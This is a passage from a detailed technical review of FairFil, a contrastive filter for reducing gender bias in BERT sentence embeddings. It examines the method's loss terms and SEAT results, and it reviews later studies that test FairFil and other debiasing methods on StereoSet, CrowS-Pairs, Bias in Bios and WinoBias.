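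The argument depends on g being a trained network. If g were a fixed similarity measure, such as the cosine, a difference in gender would lower the score of every true pair, and training would tend to remove that difference. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) prove a result of this kind in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They divide the factors behind an observation into content, which is the same in both versions, and style, which may change. An encoder keeps all the content and none of the style if it makes its outputs for the two versions as similar as possible while spreading its outputs evenly over the available space. InfoNCE approximates this objective when the score measures similarity and there are many candidates.

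Their proof covers factors that vary smoothly, so it doesn't strictly apply to a switch between "he" and "she". The idea still applies, though, because you can't tell from two identical outputs which sentence was about the man. But FairFil's loss only requires g to identify which outputs belong together, even if they differ, and a two-layer network can learn to match opposites as well as equals.

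### What could still have lowered the bias scores

Even without the regulariser, FairFil had a lower average SEAT score than untreated BERT. Several explanations are possible, and the experiments can't distinguish between them.

Part of the answer may be that keeping gender information does little to improve the filter's training objective. If the 183,060 training sentences are distinct and equally likely to be drawn, a sentence and its reversible copy share ln 183,060 = 12.1 nats of information, but InfoNCE cannot exceed 4.85 nats with batches of 128. Two sentences that differ only in gender will rarely be in the same batch, so topic and wording are nearly always enough to identify a sentence's copy. The filter could then lose gender information with almost no effect on that objective, although this alone does not explain why it would.

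The filter may remove gender information because of how the score function g learns. Paired sentences are identical except for gender, which is opposite. At first, g probably learns to give higher scores to pairs that are more similar overall. While it does, the gender difference lowers the scores of true pairs, so gradient descent makes the filter reduce that difference.

Tschannen and colleagues showed experimentally that InfoNCE can lead a network to suppress information that a pair shares. They trained networks on the top and bottom halves of images of handwritten digits, with the same random noise added to both halves. Keeping the noise would have maximised the mutual information, and the networks started out close to keeping everything. During training they became increasingly hard to invert, apparently because they suppressed much of the noise. InfoNCE and the accuracy of a digit classifier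 trained on the outputs both increased.

However, that experiment used a simple score function with one table of weights. Tschannen and colleagues separately tried a network that takes both embeddings at once, as FairFil's g probably does. The resulting embeddings were barely more useful for recognising digits than the raw pixels, so the helpful side effect may be weaker in FairFil. Ryu and colleagues also found that a modified InfoNCE, which estimates mutual information much more accurately, did not produce embeddings that worked better in later tasks. The effect of contrastive training on an embedding seems to depend a lot on the networks and the optimisation, and only loosely on mutual information.

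The drop could also have little to do with gender. SEAT compares angles between embeddings, and any new layer changes those angles. After a ReLU, for instance, no output value is negative, so all cosine similarities lie between 0 and 1. It would help to score two control filters, one with random weights and one trained on unchanged copies instead of swapped ones. If either lowered the SEAT scores about as much as FairFil, the counterfactual pairs would not be responsible. Cheng and colleagues report neither control. They also did not train a probe to predict gender from the filter's output, which would be the most direct test of whether the output still encodes gender.

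### What the regulariser adds

The regulariser does not have the same weakness. Keeping gender in d always makes the sensitive attribute word easier to predict, which raises the quantity the regulariser is meant to lower. If the true mutual information between d and w fell to zero, no classifier could tell from d whether the original sentence contained "he" or "she".

This target covers more than gender, because the embedding w also differs between words of the same gender, such as "he", "father" and "guy". If all 20 words on the list were equally common, knowing the word would provide ln 20 = 3.0 nats of information, of which only 0.69 would be about gender. The rest is ordinary meaning, such as whether a sentence is about a parent. Making d independent of a simple group label, as some later methods try to do, would require removing less information.

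The two terms of the loss can also conflict. If "he" is more common than "she" in the training sentences about football, a filtered embedding that preserves the topic also carries information about the pronoun. Making the embedding completely independent of the pronoun would require the filter to discard some information about the topic, which the InfoNCE term rewards it for keeping. Algorithm 1 makes this conflict worse than necessary because it computes the CLUB term only from the original sentences and their words. If it also included the copies with their swapped words, football would occur equally often with both genders, and the filter could remove gender information while preserving the topic.

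### Names, occupations and style

The method assumes that the bias in a sentence's embedding is "only caused by the sensitive words", an assumption Cheng and colleagues call reasonable. This fits poorly with their argument that a sentence can be biased even when each of its words is unbiased. Because of this assumption, every word that is not on the list of sensitive words is the same in both sentences, so the contrastive term treats it as part of the meaning and rewards the filter for preserving it.

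The problem is clearest with first names. The only names among the ten pairs are Mary and John, so "Amy finished her shift" becomes "Amy finished his shift". Because "Amy" appears in both sentences, it helps g match them, and training rewards the filter for keeping the name along with whatever it implies about gender. Of the 16 names in the career test, only John is on the list. FairFil can weaken the gender information in the other 15 only as far as BERT represents it in the same way as the gender of words like "she".

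In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of leaving names out of a swap. They retrained word vectors on altered text, so their method is not post-hoc, but it also depends on a word list. In one version, they added a copy of the training text with pairs of gendered words swapped. In another, they used US Social Security records to pair the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender by how common and how gender-specific they are. They then swapped both words and names in a random half of the documents, without adding a copy. The table gives WEAT effect sizes for vectors trained on Gigaword, a large collection of news text.

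| Test | Original text | Gendered words swapped | Names swapped too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and arts | 1.32 | 0.67 | −0.19 |
| Science and arts | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Career and family | 1.74 | 1.79 | 1.45 |

Swapping gendered words alone lowered the scores on the mathematics and science tests, which use such words, but not on the career test, which uses first names. Swapping names too lowered the career score slightly. On Wikipedia text, swapping gendered words alone barely changed the mathematics and career scores and slightly raised the science score.

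*Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) points out that leaving names unswapped can also produce sentences that make no sense. One earlier remedy was to leave a pronoun unchanged if it refers to a named person. Hall Maudslay and colleagues warn that this can strengthen a bias. If "Tom … He is a successful and powerful executive" stays the same in the copy, the training text contains the association twice. FairFil swaps the pronoun in such a sentence, so it avoids this problem but keeps "Tom".

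A longer list would help with names but not with occupations, since a word like "plumber" stays in both sentences of a pair. Occupation alone also predicts gender with at least 62% accuracy in the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected, according to *TaCo* (2023). An embedding that perfectly preserves occupation must therefore allow gender to be predicted at least that accurately.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data, where they knew the true factors. When style was independent of content, the trained encoder discarded nearly all of it, and a predictor could explain only 7% of the variation in style from the embeddings. When style depended on content, the predictor could explain 80%, even though the encoder was trained the same way. Even a filter that removed every trace of the swapped words would therefore leave gender partly predictable wherever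 gender correlates with a text's topic.

People's gender also shows in how biographies are written. De-Arteaga and colleagues' gender classifiers were up to 68.2% accurate without names and pronouns. They were trained on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations, so occupation can't explain that accuracy. Deleting names, pronouns and titles also made their occupation classifier give more weight to the word "women" for every occupation. A classifier trained on FairFil's output could shift to such substitutes in the same way. FairFil's list includes "woman" and "mother" but not "women" or "husband".

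## What FairFil achieved in its own experiments (2021)

Cheng and colleagues tested the fair filter on one encoder, BERT, and one sensitive topic, gender. They measured bias with the six gender SEATs that Liang and colleagues had used for Sent-Debias. To check that the filtered embeddings were still useful, they also used the same three tasks: SST-2 (film reviews), CoLA (grammar) and QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question). They report no results for religion or race, whereas Liang and colleagues had tested Sent-Debias on religion and on a second encoder, ELMo.

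The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Four reviewers rated it 7, 6, 6 and 7 out of 10, according to *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2021 OpenReview Data* by the GitHub user evanzd. The average across that year's submissions was 5.37. The collection does not include the reviewers' reasons.

### A frozen encoder and a fine-tuned one

The experiments cover two different situations. In one, Cheng and colleagues trained the filter on embeddings from ordinary pretrained BERT, kept the encoder frozen and ran SEAT on the filter's output. A customer with access only to embeddings could use this kind of post-hoc debiasing.

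In the other, they kept the trained filter fixed and fine-tuned BERT on one of the tasks. Each training sentence passes through BERT, then the filter, then a classifier. Training propagates the classifier's errors back through the filter to adjust BERT's parameters. This changes the encoder, so someone who receives only embeddings could not do it.

Cheng and colleagues argue that keeping the filter fixed makes the comparison with Sent-Debias fair. If anything, it puts FairFil at a disadvantage on the bias tests, because Liang and colleagues estimated a new bias subspace for each fine-tuned encoder, while FairFil's filter was trained on embeddings from the pretrained BERT and then applied to those from a fine-tuned version.

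The baselines are a bigger concern. The scores for untreated BERT and Sent-Debias match those of Liang and colleagues to three decimals on every test, apart from the missing signs. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the training sentences, so a new run would almost certainly have given different numbers. Cheng and colleagues probably reused the published figures or the original models. If so, the fine-tuned scores with and without the filter come from different training runs, and some of the difference between them may not be due to the filter.

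The comparison on pretrained BERT avoids this problem because everyone uses the same published parameters. But Cheng and colleagues don't state which of BERT's vectors they used as the sentence embedding, and this choice can change SEAT scores considerably.

### Average bias scores

The table shows the average absolute effect size over the six tests. The fourth column shows results for a filter trained with the contrastive term alone, without the regulariser that penalises information about the sensitive attribute word.

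| Version of BERT | Original | Sent-Debias | FairFil without regulariser | FairFil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.354 | 0.256 | 0.179 | 0.150 |
| After SST-2 | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.182 |
| After CoLA | 0.181 | 0.217 | 0.141 | 0.120 |
| After QNLI | 0.365 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.222 |

FairFil has the lowest average in every row. On pretrained BERT it cut the average by 58%, about twice the reduction from Sent-Debias (28%). It also lowered the average after CoLA, where Sent-Debias had raised it.

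Cheng and colleagues describe FairFil's lead over Sent-Debias as "significant", but they report no significance test, and the figures have no error bars. After SST-2 the lead is only 0.03. On individual tests, FairFil scored closer to zero than Sent-Debias in 14 of 24 cases. It did so in 9 of 12 cases on pretrained BERT and after CoLA, but in only 5 of 12 after SST-2 and QNLI.

### Individual tests

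The next table compares the original scores with FairFil's. Bold marks scores that moved further from zero.

| Test | Pretrained | After SST-2 | After CoLA | After QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career, names | 0.477 → 0.182 | **0.036 → 0.218** | **0.009 → 0.034** | 0.261 → 0.103 |
| Career, group terms | 0.108 → 0.076 | **0.010 → 0.377** | 0.199 → 0.119 | **0.155 → 0.206** |
| Mathematics, group terms | 0.253 → 0.124 | **0.219 → 0.263** | 0.268 → 0.092 | 0.584 → 0.323 |
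| Mathematics, names | 0.254 → 0.082 | 1.153 → 0.099 | 0.150 → 0.101 | 0.581 → 0.288 |
| Science, group terms | 0.399 → 0.204 | **0.103 → 0.127** | 0.425 → 0.249 | **0.087 → 0.245** |
| Science, names | 0.636 → 0.235 | 0.222 → 0.005 | **0.032 → 0.127** | 0.521 → 0.167 |

The results on pretrained BERT are the most convincing. All six scores fell, by 30% to 68%. They fell even on the three tests that use first names, although John was the only one of those names on the list of words to swap.

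The results after fine-tuning are much less consistent. On the model fine-tuned on SST-2, FairFil made four of the six scores worse, and the association between group terms and careers rose from 0.010 to 0.377. The average still fell, but only because the score on the mathematics test with names dropped from 1.153 to 0.099. The average of the other five scores rose from 0.118 to 0.198, while Sent-Debias averaged 0.103 on the same five.

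Across all four versions of BERT, 13 of the 14 original scores above 0.2 fell, while seven of the ten below 0.2 rose. A filter that weakened every association by a similar proportion would have lowered all of them. The scores after fine-tuning look more as if training BERT with the filter on top had produced a new set of moderate scores, with little connection to the old ones.

Cheng and colleagues report only the absolute values of the remaining associations, not their direction. A score of 0.377 could mean that the encoder associates careers with men or that it associates them with women. With Sent-Debias, for example, the apparent drop from 1.153 to 0.755 was a reversal in the direction of the association.

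### How low a score can go by chance

An encoder with no gender association would not score exactly 0 on these tests, because the names and words in the two groups differ in other ways. We can estimate the typical distance from 0. The career test with names puts eight names per gender into eight templates, giving 64 sentences per gender. Suppose the association scores of these sentences varied at random, independently of gender and of each other. The difference between the two group averages would then have a standard deviation of √(1/64 + 1/64), or 0.18, measured in standard deviations of the individual scores. Its absolute value would average about 0.14.

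On that test, the original BERT scored 0.477, FairFil 0.182 and Sent-Debias 0.096. BERT's score is clearly higher than chance would usually produce, but the other two are not. Sentences that share a name are not really independent, so the scores expected by chance are probably even higher. Neither paper reports the p-values that SEAT provides for checking scores against chance.

This suggests that FairFil reduced a detectable association to one that the test can hardly detect. But it also means that small differences between low scores, such as 0.150 and 0.179, are a poor basis for ranking methods.

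All the numerical evidence of debiasing in the FairFil paper comes from SEAT. Cheng and colleagues write that embeddings are fairer the closer the SEAT effect size is to zero, but a low score does not show that the bias is gone, as Liang and colleagues had acknowledged. Cheng and colleagues did not train a probe to recover gender from the filtered embeddings, and none of their three tasks measures whether a classifier treats men and women differently.

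Their only other evidence is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot. To make it, they put "he", "she" and words from several social domains into templates and averaged each word's embeddings. After filtering, the other words lay at more equal distances from "he" and "she" in the plot. Liang and colleagues had published a similar plot for Sent-Debias. T-SNE is designed mainly to keep close neighbours together and can distort longer distances considerably, so such a plot illustrates the aim of debiasing better than it measures the result. Cosine similarities between the original 768-dimensional vectors would have been more informative.

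### Accuracy on the three tasks

FairFil also did better than Sent-Debias on the tasks (higher is better):

| Task | Original | Sent-Debias | FairFil without regulariser | FairFil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.7 | 89.1 | 91.7 | 91.6 |
| CoLA | 57.6 | 55.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| QNLI | 91.3 | 90.6 | 91.0 | 90.8 |

The two methods differed most on film reviews, where FairFil lost 1.1 points and Sent-Debias lost 3.6. On CoLA, FairFil lost half as much as Sent-Debias, and on QNLI the two were nearly equal.

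Cheng and colleagues label all three rows as accuracy and call CoLA a sentiment task, but CoLA tests whether sentences are grammatical. Its scores are almost certainly correlations between predictions and correct answers, multiplied by 100, the usual measure for CoLA. About 70% of CoLA's sentences are grammatical, so a classifier that always answered "grammatical" would easily beat an accuracy of 57.6%.

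Cheng and colleagues conclude that a learned filter preserves more of a sentence's meaning than subtracting directions does. Their experiment doesn't test this well, because they fine-tuned BERT beneath the filter. A film-review classifier needs only one number from the embedding, a measure of how positive the review is. Even if the filter discarded most of the original meaning, BERT could learn to encode sentiment in whatever the filter lets through. The released code for Sent-Debias also fine-tunes BERT, so both methods may have benefited from this. If so, the scores measure how well BERT can adapt to each correction rather than how much of the original embedding remains.

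Cheng and colleagues report no task scores for the frozen BERT because, they say, the pretrained model does not belong to any particular task. But they could have frozen both BERT and the filter and trained only a classifier on the output, which would have been the experiment closest to the method's intended use. The best bias score (0.150) and the good task scores come from different systems, and the paper does not show that a user could get both from a frozen encoder. Comparing the filtered embeddings with human ratings of sentence similarity would also help show how much meaning they retain.

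### With and without the regulariser

A filter trained with only the contrastive term, without the regulariser, achieved 86% of FairFil's reduction in the average bias score on pretrained BERT. After fine-tuning, the figure was 92% for SST-2, 66% for CoLA and 69% for QNLI.

Most of the measured improvement comes from the part of the method whose effect on gender is least clear. This is surprising, because only the regulariser directly penalises gender information.

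On pretrained BERT, adding the regulariser lowered all six scores, though the average fell only slightly, from 0.179 to 0.150. On the fine-tuned versions, the regulariser lowered nine of the 18 scores and raised the other nine. The average after fine-tuning on CoLA improved only because the score on the career test with names fell from 0.273 to 0.034. The other five tests averaged 0.114 without the regulariser and 0.138 with it. One possible reason for these mixed results is that the regulariser removed what the pretrained BERT had encoded about the sensitive words, and fine-tuning then changed how BERT encodes them.

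In the ablation, the regulariser lowered the score by 0.1 points on SST-2 and 0.2 points on QNLI, and left the CoLA score unchanged. The public development set usually used to score SST-2 has 872 sentences, so 0.1 points is about one sentence. Cheng and colleagues nonetheless interpret the ablation as a trade-off between fairness and preserving meaning.

The ablation also compares only two settings, no regulariser and one unstated weight β. Training a series of filters with increasing β, each several times, would show whether bias keeps falling and when accuracy starts to drop. The results would also help users choose a weight for their own application.

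### Training on less data

Cheng and colleagues also tested how much text the filter needs. They took the 13,750 sentences from WikiText-2 that Liang and colleagues had used for the same purpose, divided them into five equal parts, and trained the filter on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of them. They repeated the training five times for each amount and measured the bias of the fine-tuned versions of BERT.

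Both FairFil and Sent-Debias generally gave lower and less variable bias scores with more data. With only 20% of the sentences, FairFil removed more bias than Sent-Debias, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign of better data efficiency. That conclusion goes somewhat too far, because a method that works better with every amount of data will also work better with a small amount. Showing that FairFil needs less data would require comparing how quickly each method approaches its own best score.

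The experiment varies the amount of training along with the amount of data. If the batch size and number of passes matched those in the main experiment, the filter received about 215 updates with 2,750 sentences and about 1,070 with all 13,750, compared with roughly 14,300 in the main experiment. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a filter trained for 215 updates may still resemble the random layer it started as, so part of its effect on the bias scores could come simply from adding a layer.

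## Tests by other researchers on other measures and tasks (2021–2022)

Cheng and colleagues measured bias only with SEAT. In 2022, He and colleagues tested FairFil on five other bias benchmarks as a baseline for MABEL, their contrastive method that retrains the encoder. They found no released code for FairFil, so they wrote their own version from the paper. They left out the regulariser because it had changed the average SEAT score very little.

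Their version averaged 0.188 on the six gender SEATs, close to the 0.179 that Cheng and colleagues had reported for a filter without the regulariser. The individual scores match less well. On the science test with names, for example, the new version scored 0.530 and the original 0.320. The results below are therefore for a close variant of FairFil, not the full method.

### Predicting missing words

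StereoSet gives a model a sentence with a gap and three candidate words. Meade and colleagues give the example "our housekeeper is …", where "Mexican" fits a stereotype, "American" contradicts it and "computer" is unrelated. The stereotype score is the percentage of examples in which the model ranks the stereotyped word above the contradicting one, so 50 is ideal. The language modelling score is the percentage in which it ranks a meaningful word above the unrelated one, so 100 is ideal.

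On the gender examples, FairFil lowered BERT's stereotype score from 60.28 to 50.93, close to the ideal of 50. But the language modelling score fell from 84.17 to 44.85, so the filtered model apparently no longer ranked sensible words above senseless ones. Meade and colleagues point out that a model that chooses at random also has an expected stereotype score of 50.

FairFil probably scored poorly because its output differs from the vectors BERT's prediction head was trained on. To predict a missing word, this head turns BERT's vector at the gap into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. He and colleagues attribute FairFil's poor score to the filter's lack of training with such a head. The filter's ReLU also removes all negative numbers, which the head would normally receive. MABEL showed a similar pattern when He and colleagues trained it without a word-prediction task. Its language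 modelling score dropped from 84.6 to 55.8, and its stereotype score moved to 51.1.

This isn't evidence against the filter either. Search and classification with sentence embeddings don't need a prediction head, so StereoSet is a poor measure of the filter's effect on those uses.

CrowS-Pairs has the same problem. It contains pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, such as "people who live in trailers are alcoholics" and the same sentence about mansions. Its score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the differing words a higher probability in the stereotyped version. On the 266 gender pairs, FairFil scored 49.03 and BERT 57.25. Choosing at random on so few pairs would give an average score of 50, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. FairFil's standard deviation over three runs was 3.43.

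### Decisions after fine-tuning

He and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, with the fixed filter on top, on tasks that reveal unequal treatment. The table shows averages over three runs. Lower is better for the gaps, and higher is better for the other rows.

| Measure | BERT | Sent-Debias | FairFil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios, accuracy (%) | 84.14 | 83.56 | 83.18 |
| Bias in Bios, overall gap (points) | 1.189 | 1.180 | 0.746 |
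| Bias in Bios, root mean square gap | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.142 |
| Bias-NLI, fraction neutral | 0.879 | 0.911 | 0.883 |
| WinoBias, type 1 gap (points) | 32.79 | 30.98 | 32.43 |
| WinoBias, type 2 gap (points) | 12.48 | 11.44 | 14.03 |
| GLUE average | 81.8 | 79.4 | 80.9 |

Bias in Bios, a set of biographies from De-Arteaga and colleagues, is used to test how well a classifier recognises people's occupations. The true positive rate is the share of people in a group whose occupation the classifier gets right. The overall gap is the difference in this rate between all men and all women, so opposite gaps in different occupations can cancel. Suppose a classifier recognises male surgeons 10 percentage points more often than female surgeons, and female nurses 10 points more often than male nurses. If these are the only occupations and the four groups are the same size, the overall gap is 0. The root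 mean square gap avoids this cancelling by squaring the gap in each occupation, averaging the squares and taking the square root. It is 10 points in this example, and in Bias in Bios it is calculated over 28 occupations.

FairFil reduced the overall gap by more than a third but left the root mean square gap almost unchanged, at about 14 points. The smaller overall gap is not much of a gain, because it shrank only through accuracy falling more for men (1.17 points) than for women (0.72 points). FairFil's overall gap also had a standard deviation of 0.41 between runs, about as large as the improvement.

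WinoBias tests whether a system links a pronoun to the right occupation. Type 1 sentences require knowledge of the world, as in "The developer argued with the designer because he did not like the design". In type 2 sentences, such as "The secretary called the mover and asked her to come", grammar is enough. WinoBias measures bias as the gap in F1, which combines precision and recall, between sentences that match a stereotype and sentences that contradict it. With FairFil, F1 on type 2 sentences fell from 94.67 to 91.40 when they matched the stereotype and from 82.20 to 77.37 when they contradicted it, so the gap widened. One possible reason is that this task uses the vectors of individual tokens, whereas Cheng and colleagues designed the filter for sentence embeddings.

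Bias-NLI uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. "The nurse ate a bagel" neither implies nor contradicts "The woman ate a bagel", so the correct label is "neutral". BERT labeled 87.9% of such pairs "neutral" and FairFil 88.3%, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs.

FairFil averaged 0.9 points below BERT on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of general language tasks that includes SST-2, CoLA and QNLI. Such averages may hide some of the damage, because debiasing should mostly affect sentences with gendered or stereotyped words. In *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) compared results on items that contain such words and found that ordinary benchmark scores consistently understate the effect of debiasing.

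### With the encoder frozen

Cheng and colleagues reported no task results for a frozen BERT, but He and colleagues provide some in their appendix. When they trained only a linear classifier on the biographies, FairFil lowered accuracy from 79.63% to 74.69%. The overall gap narrowed slightly, from 1.436 to 1.357 points, but the root mean square gap grew from 0.200 to 0.225. Sent-Debias lowered accuracy almost as much, to 75.55%, and barely changed the root mean square gap (0.195).

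They also trained simple classifiers on frozen embeddings for seven tasks from SentEval, another collection of language tests. BERT averaged 83.73, FairFil 80.57 and Sent-Debias 74.33. FairFil scored below BERT on six of the seven tasks, including by 5.1 points on SST-2 film reviews. After fine-tuning, it scored 92.4 on SST-2 to BERT's 92.3, so fine-tuning evidently compensated for information the filter discards.

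On Bias-NLI, the frozen FairFil gave "neutral" an average probability of 0.348, compared with 0.409 for BERT in an earlier study. Guessing at random among the three possible answers would give 0.333, so the lower score suggests that the filter left too little information for the task, not that it made BERT more sexist.

### Five debiasing methods compared

Meade and colleagues did not include FairFil in their survey, but they tested Sent-Debias and four other methods on several measures. Two of the methods train the model further, either on text with swapped gendered words or with increased dropout. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removes the directions it uses and repeats the process. Self-Debias prompts the model to produce discriminatory text and then lowers the probability of the words this makes likelier. The results for gender in BERT were:

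| Method | SEAT average | StereoSet stereotype score | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet language score | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 60.28 | 57.25 | 84.17 | 77.74 |
| Swapped text | 0.722 | 59.61 | 56.11 | 83.08 | 77.52 |
| Dropout | 0.765 | 60.66 | 55.34 | 83.04 | 76.28 |
| INLP | 0.204 | 57.25 | 51.15 | 80.63 | 76.76 |
| Sent-Debias | 0.434 | 59.37 | 52.29 | 84.20 | 77.81 |
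| Self-Debias | – | 59.34 | 52.29 | 84.09 | – |

The measures often gave conflicting results. Training on swapped text and increasing dropout both increased BERT's measured bias on SEAT but decreased it on CrowS-Pairs. INLP scored best on all three bias measures, but also had the largest drop in language modelling. On GPT-2, Sent-Debias reduced the stereotype score more than any other method, from 62.65 to 56.05, but it raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 30.2 to 65.5.

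Results for race and religion were less consistent. Sent-Debias slightly raised BERT's racial stereotype scores on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. On the 105 religion examples in CrowS-Pairs, it lowered GPT-2's score from 62.86 to 35.24, which is further from the ideal of 50.

Meade and colleagues judged Self-Debias the strongest method because it lowered stereotype scores for gender, race and religion with little loss in language modelling ability. However, it changes only the model's word probabilities, so it doesn't help someone who needs debiased embeddings. They also stressed that StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and SEAT cannot show that a model is unbiased.

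Meade and colleagues measured a tiny gain on GLUE from applying Sent-Debias, while He and colleagues, using the original code and data, measured a loss of 2.4 points. This difference may be partly because Meade and colleagues estimated the bias subspace from Wikipedia rather than from the original data.

### Do bias scores predict unfair decisions?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this by raising and lowering the bias of word2vec and fastText vectors. For some versions, they removed either stereotyped sentences or sentences that contradicted stereotypes from the training text. For others, they moved vectors such as those for "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or farther apart. They computed a WEAT score for each version, then fed the frozen vectors to systems that resolve pronouns or detect hate speech and compared the systems' performance across groups.

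For pronouns, WEAT scores had a moderate positive correlation with unequal performance when the vectors came from word2vec, but no significant correlation with fastText. For hate speech in English, the correlation for recall was positive when the researchers had moved the vectors and negative when they had changed the text. In Spanish, the gender results showed no positive correlation. The researchers left out methods that subtract a gender direction because they expected these to change WEAT scores without changing decisions.

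The two kinds of measure may disagree partly because they test different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists drawn from the task data. The correlations with WinoBias were then moderate to high, but those with hate speech detection stayed near zero. Vectors with a WEAT score of 0 still produced an F1 difference of about 0.1 on WinoBias.

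In studies of sentence encoders and language models, results also depend on the choice of test. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found strong correlations between some intrinsic measures and unequal results on Bias in Bios, though it used only five models. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reexamined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with unfair decisions when both were computed on the same dataset. The correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the intrinsic measure was computed on WinoBias sentences.

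Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) ran the broadest of these tests in *Debiasing isn't enough!* They made three debiased versions of each of seven BERT-type models, for a total of 28 models including the originals. They compared three intrinsic measures with bias in three tasks: Bias in Bios, an inference test like Bias-NLI, and a test of whether a model rates "A nurse is walking" as more similar to "A woman is walking" than to "A man is walking".

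Only two of the nine rank correlations were significant, at 0.53 and 0.30, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The three for Bias in Bios were all slightly negative. Debiasing generally lowered the intrinsic scores and the bias in the similarity task, but it tended to increase bias in the other two tasks. Measuring intrinsic bias again after fine-tuning produced only one significant correlation (0.38).

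Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested Sent-Debias on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They multiplied the subtracted projection by factors of up to 50, in both directions, then fine-tuned the model to classify occupations from biographies without pronouns. The subtraction weakened RoBERTa's associations between pronouns and occupations as intended, but the classifier's decisions hardly changed. The bias per occupation at a factor of 50 correlated at 0.96 with the bias without debiasing. The size of the bias also stayed about the same, which the correlation alone would not show. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon if the biography had originally used "he".

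However, Steed and colleagues applied the subtraction at the word level and then fine-tuned the whole model. In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) came closer to the case where the encoder isn't retrained. They kept BERT frozen, trained a small network on its CLS vectors to predict occupations, and applied different debiasing methods to that network. They then trained a probe to recover gender from the network's final vectors.

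| Method | Occupation accuracy (%) | Root mean square gap (points) | Gender leakage to the probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 14.9 | 98.0 |
| Adversarial training | 81.9 | 9.4 | 88.6 |
| Gender supplied to the network | 83.7 | 9.6 | 100.0 |
| Contrastive training | 82.1 | 15.7 | 76.3 |

The network that received each person's gender as an input treated men and women more equally than the one whose vectors revealed the least about gender. Having gender as an input can help a network compensate for differences in how men's and women's biographies describe the same job. Shen and colleagues report a correlation between the two kinds of fairness of −0.222 on the biographies and 0.072 on predicting the sentiment of tweets. They computed both from simulated samples based on five runs of each method, so the correlations are weaker evidence than the direct counterexamples in the table.

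The same question has since come up for newer models. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) answers no in its title and describes a growing tendency to treat bias as a set of measurements that depend on context.

### How fine-tuning can bring bias back

Kaneko and colleagues describe two ways in which training on a task can undo debiasing. First, the training text may contain biased associations. Masculine words outnumbered feminine ones by 1.7 to 1 in the biographies they used and by 2.5 to 1 in their inference data. Second, the model can learn a bias from the labels that is absent from the text. "A nurse is walking" and "A woman is walking" are harmless sentences, but if the first is labeled as implying the second, the model learns that nurses are women.

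They measured bias every 500 training steps, up to 5,500, and it rose in all three tasks for both the original and debiased models. Some of this rise may come from learning the task rather than relearning bias. A classifier that has learned nothing performs equally badly for every group, so gaps between groups can appear as it starts to learn.

Steed and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing a pretrained RoBERTa with one that started from random weights. After fine-tuning, the two models showed nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93. The model without pretraining can only have learned this pattern from the biographies. In a regression across their experiments, a 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in women's true positive rate relative to men's. Lowering the pretrained model's bias had almost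 no effect.

When Steed and colleagues resampled the data to equalise the numbers of men and women within each occupation, the pattern of bias hardly changed (correlation 0.94). They point out that the resampled biographies keep their original wording, which itself contains clues to gender.

A frozen encoder cannot relearn anything, but the classifier on top of it can still learn from the labels to use any gender clues the filter left in the embedding.

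### The case for starting with fairer embeddings

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, are more optimistic about debiasing in advance. They fine-tuned a language model on one or more tasks with an added objective that reduces bias, replaced its classifier, and fine-tuned it again on a new task without that objective. They tested this on hate speech, toxicity, occupations and pronoun resolution, and concluded that the reduction in bias can carry over to the new task, though challenges remain.

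Kaneko and colleagues object that the evidence for this covers only one model and two datasets about gender stereotypes. Steed and colleagues see less of a conflict, reasoning that if fine-tuning can overwrite a pretrained model's biases, an extra round of fine-tuning designed to reduce bias should be able to do so too. But both experiments change the encoder's parameters, so neither directly supports using a filter on a frozen encoder.

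The starting point also seems to matter more for some tasks than for others. He and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the biographies changes the model so much that earlier debiasing has little effect, while inference relies more on what the model learned in pretraining. Their results fit this explanation. MABEL cut the type 2 gap on WinoBias from 12.48 to 3.41 points, but the root mean square gap on Bias in Bios only from 0.144 to 0.132.

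Methods that correct for gender during training on the task itself did better on the biographies. He and colleagues list published root mean square gaps of 0.115 for R-LACE, with 85.04% accuracy, and 0.067 for INLP, with only 70.50% accuracy. These methods need to know the gender of people in the training data, which a company may not have or may not be allowed to collect. He and colleagues propose debiasing both the encoder and the classifier but did not test the combination.

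## Contrastive debiasing after FairFil (2022–2026)

FairFil trains a contrastive filter and leaves the encoder frozen. Later research mostly used only one of these two ideas. Newer contrastive methods for text train the encoder itself, while research on frozen encoders has continued mainly with models that handle both images and text.

### MABEL and its entailment pairs

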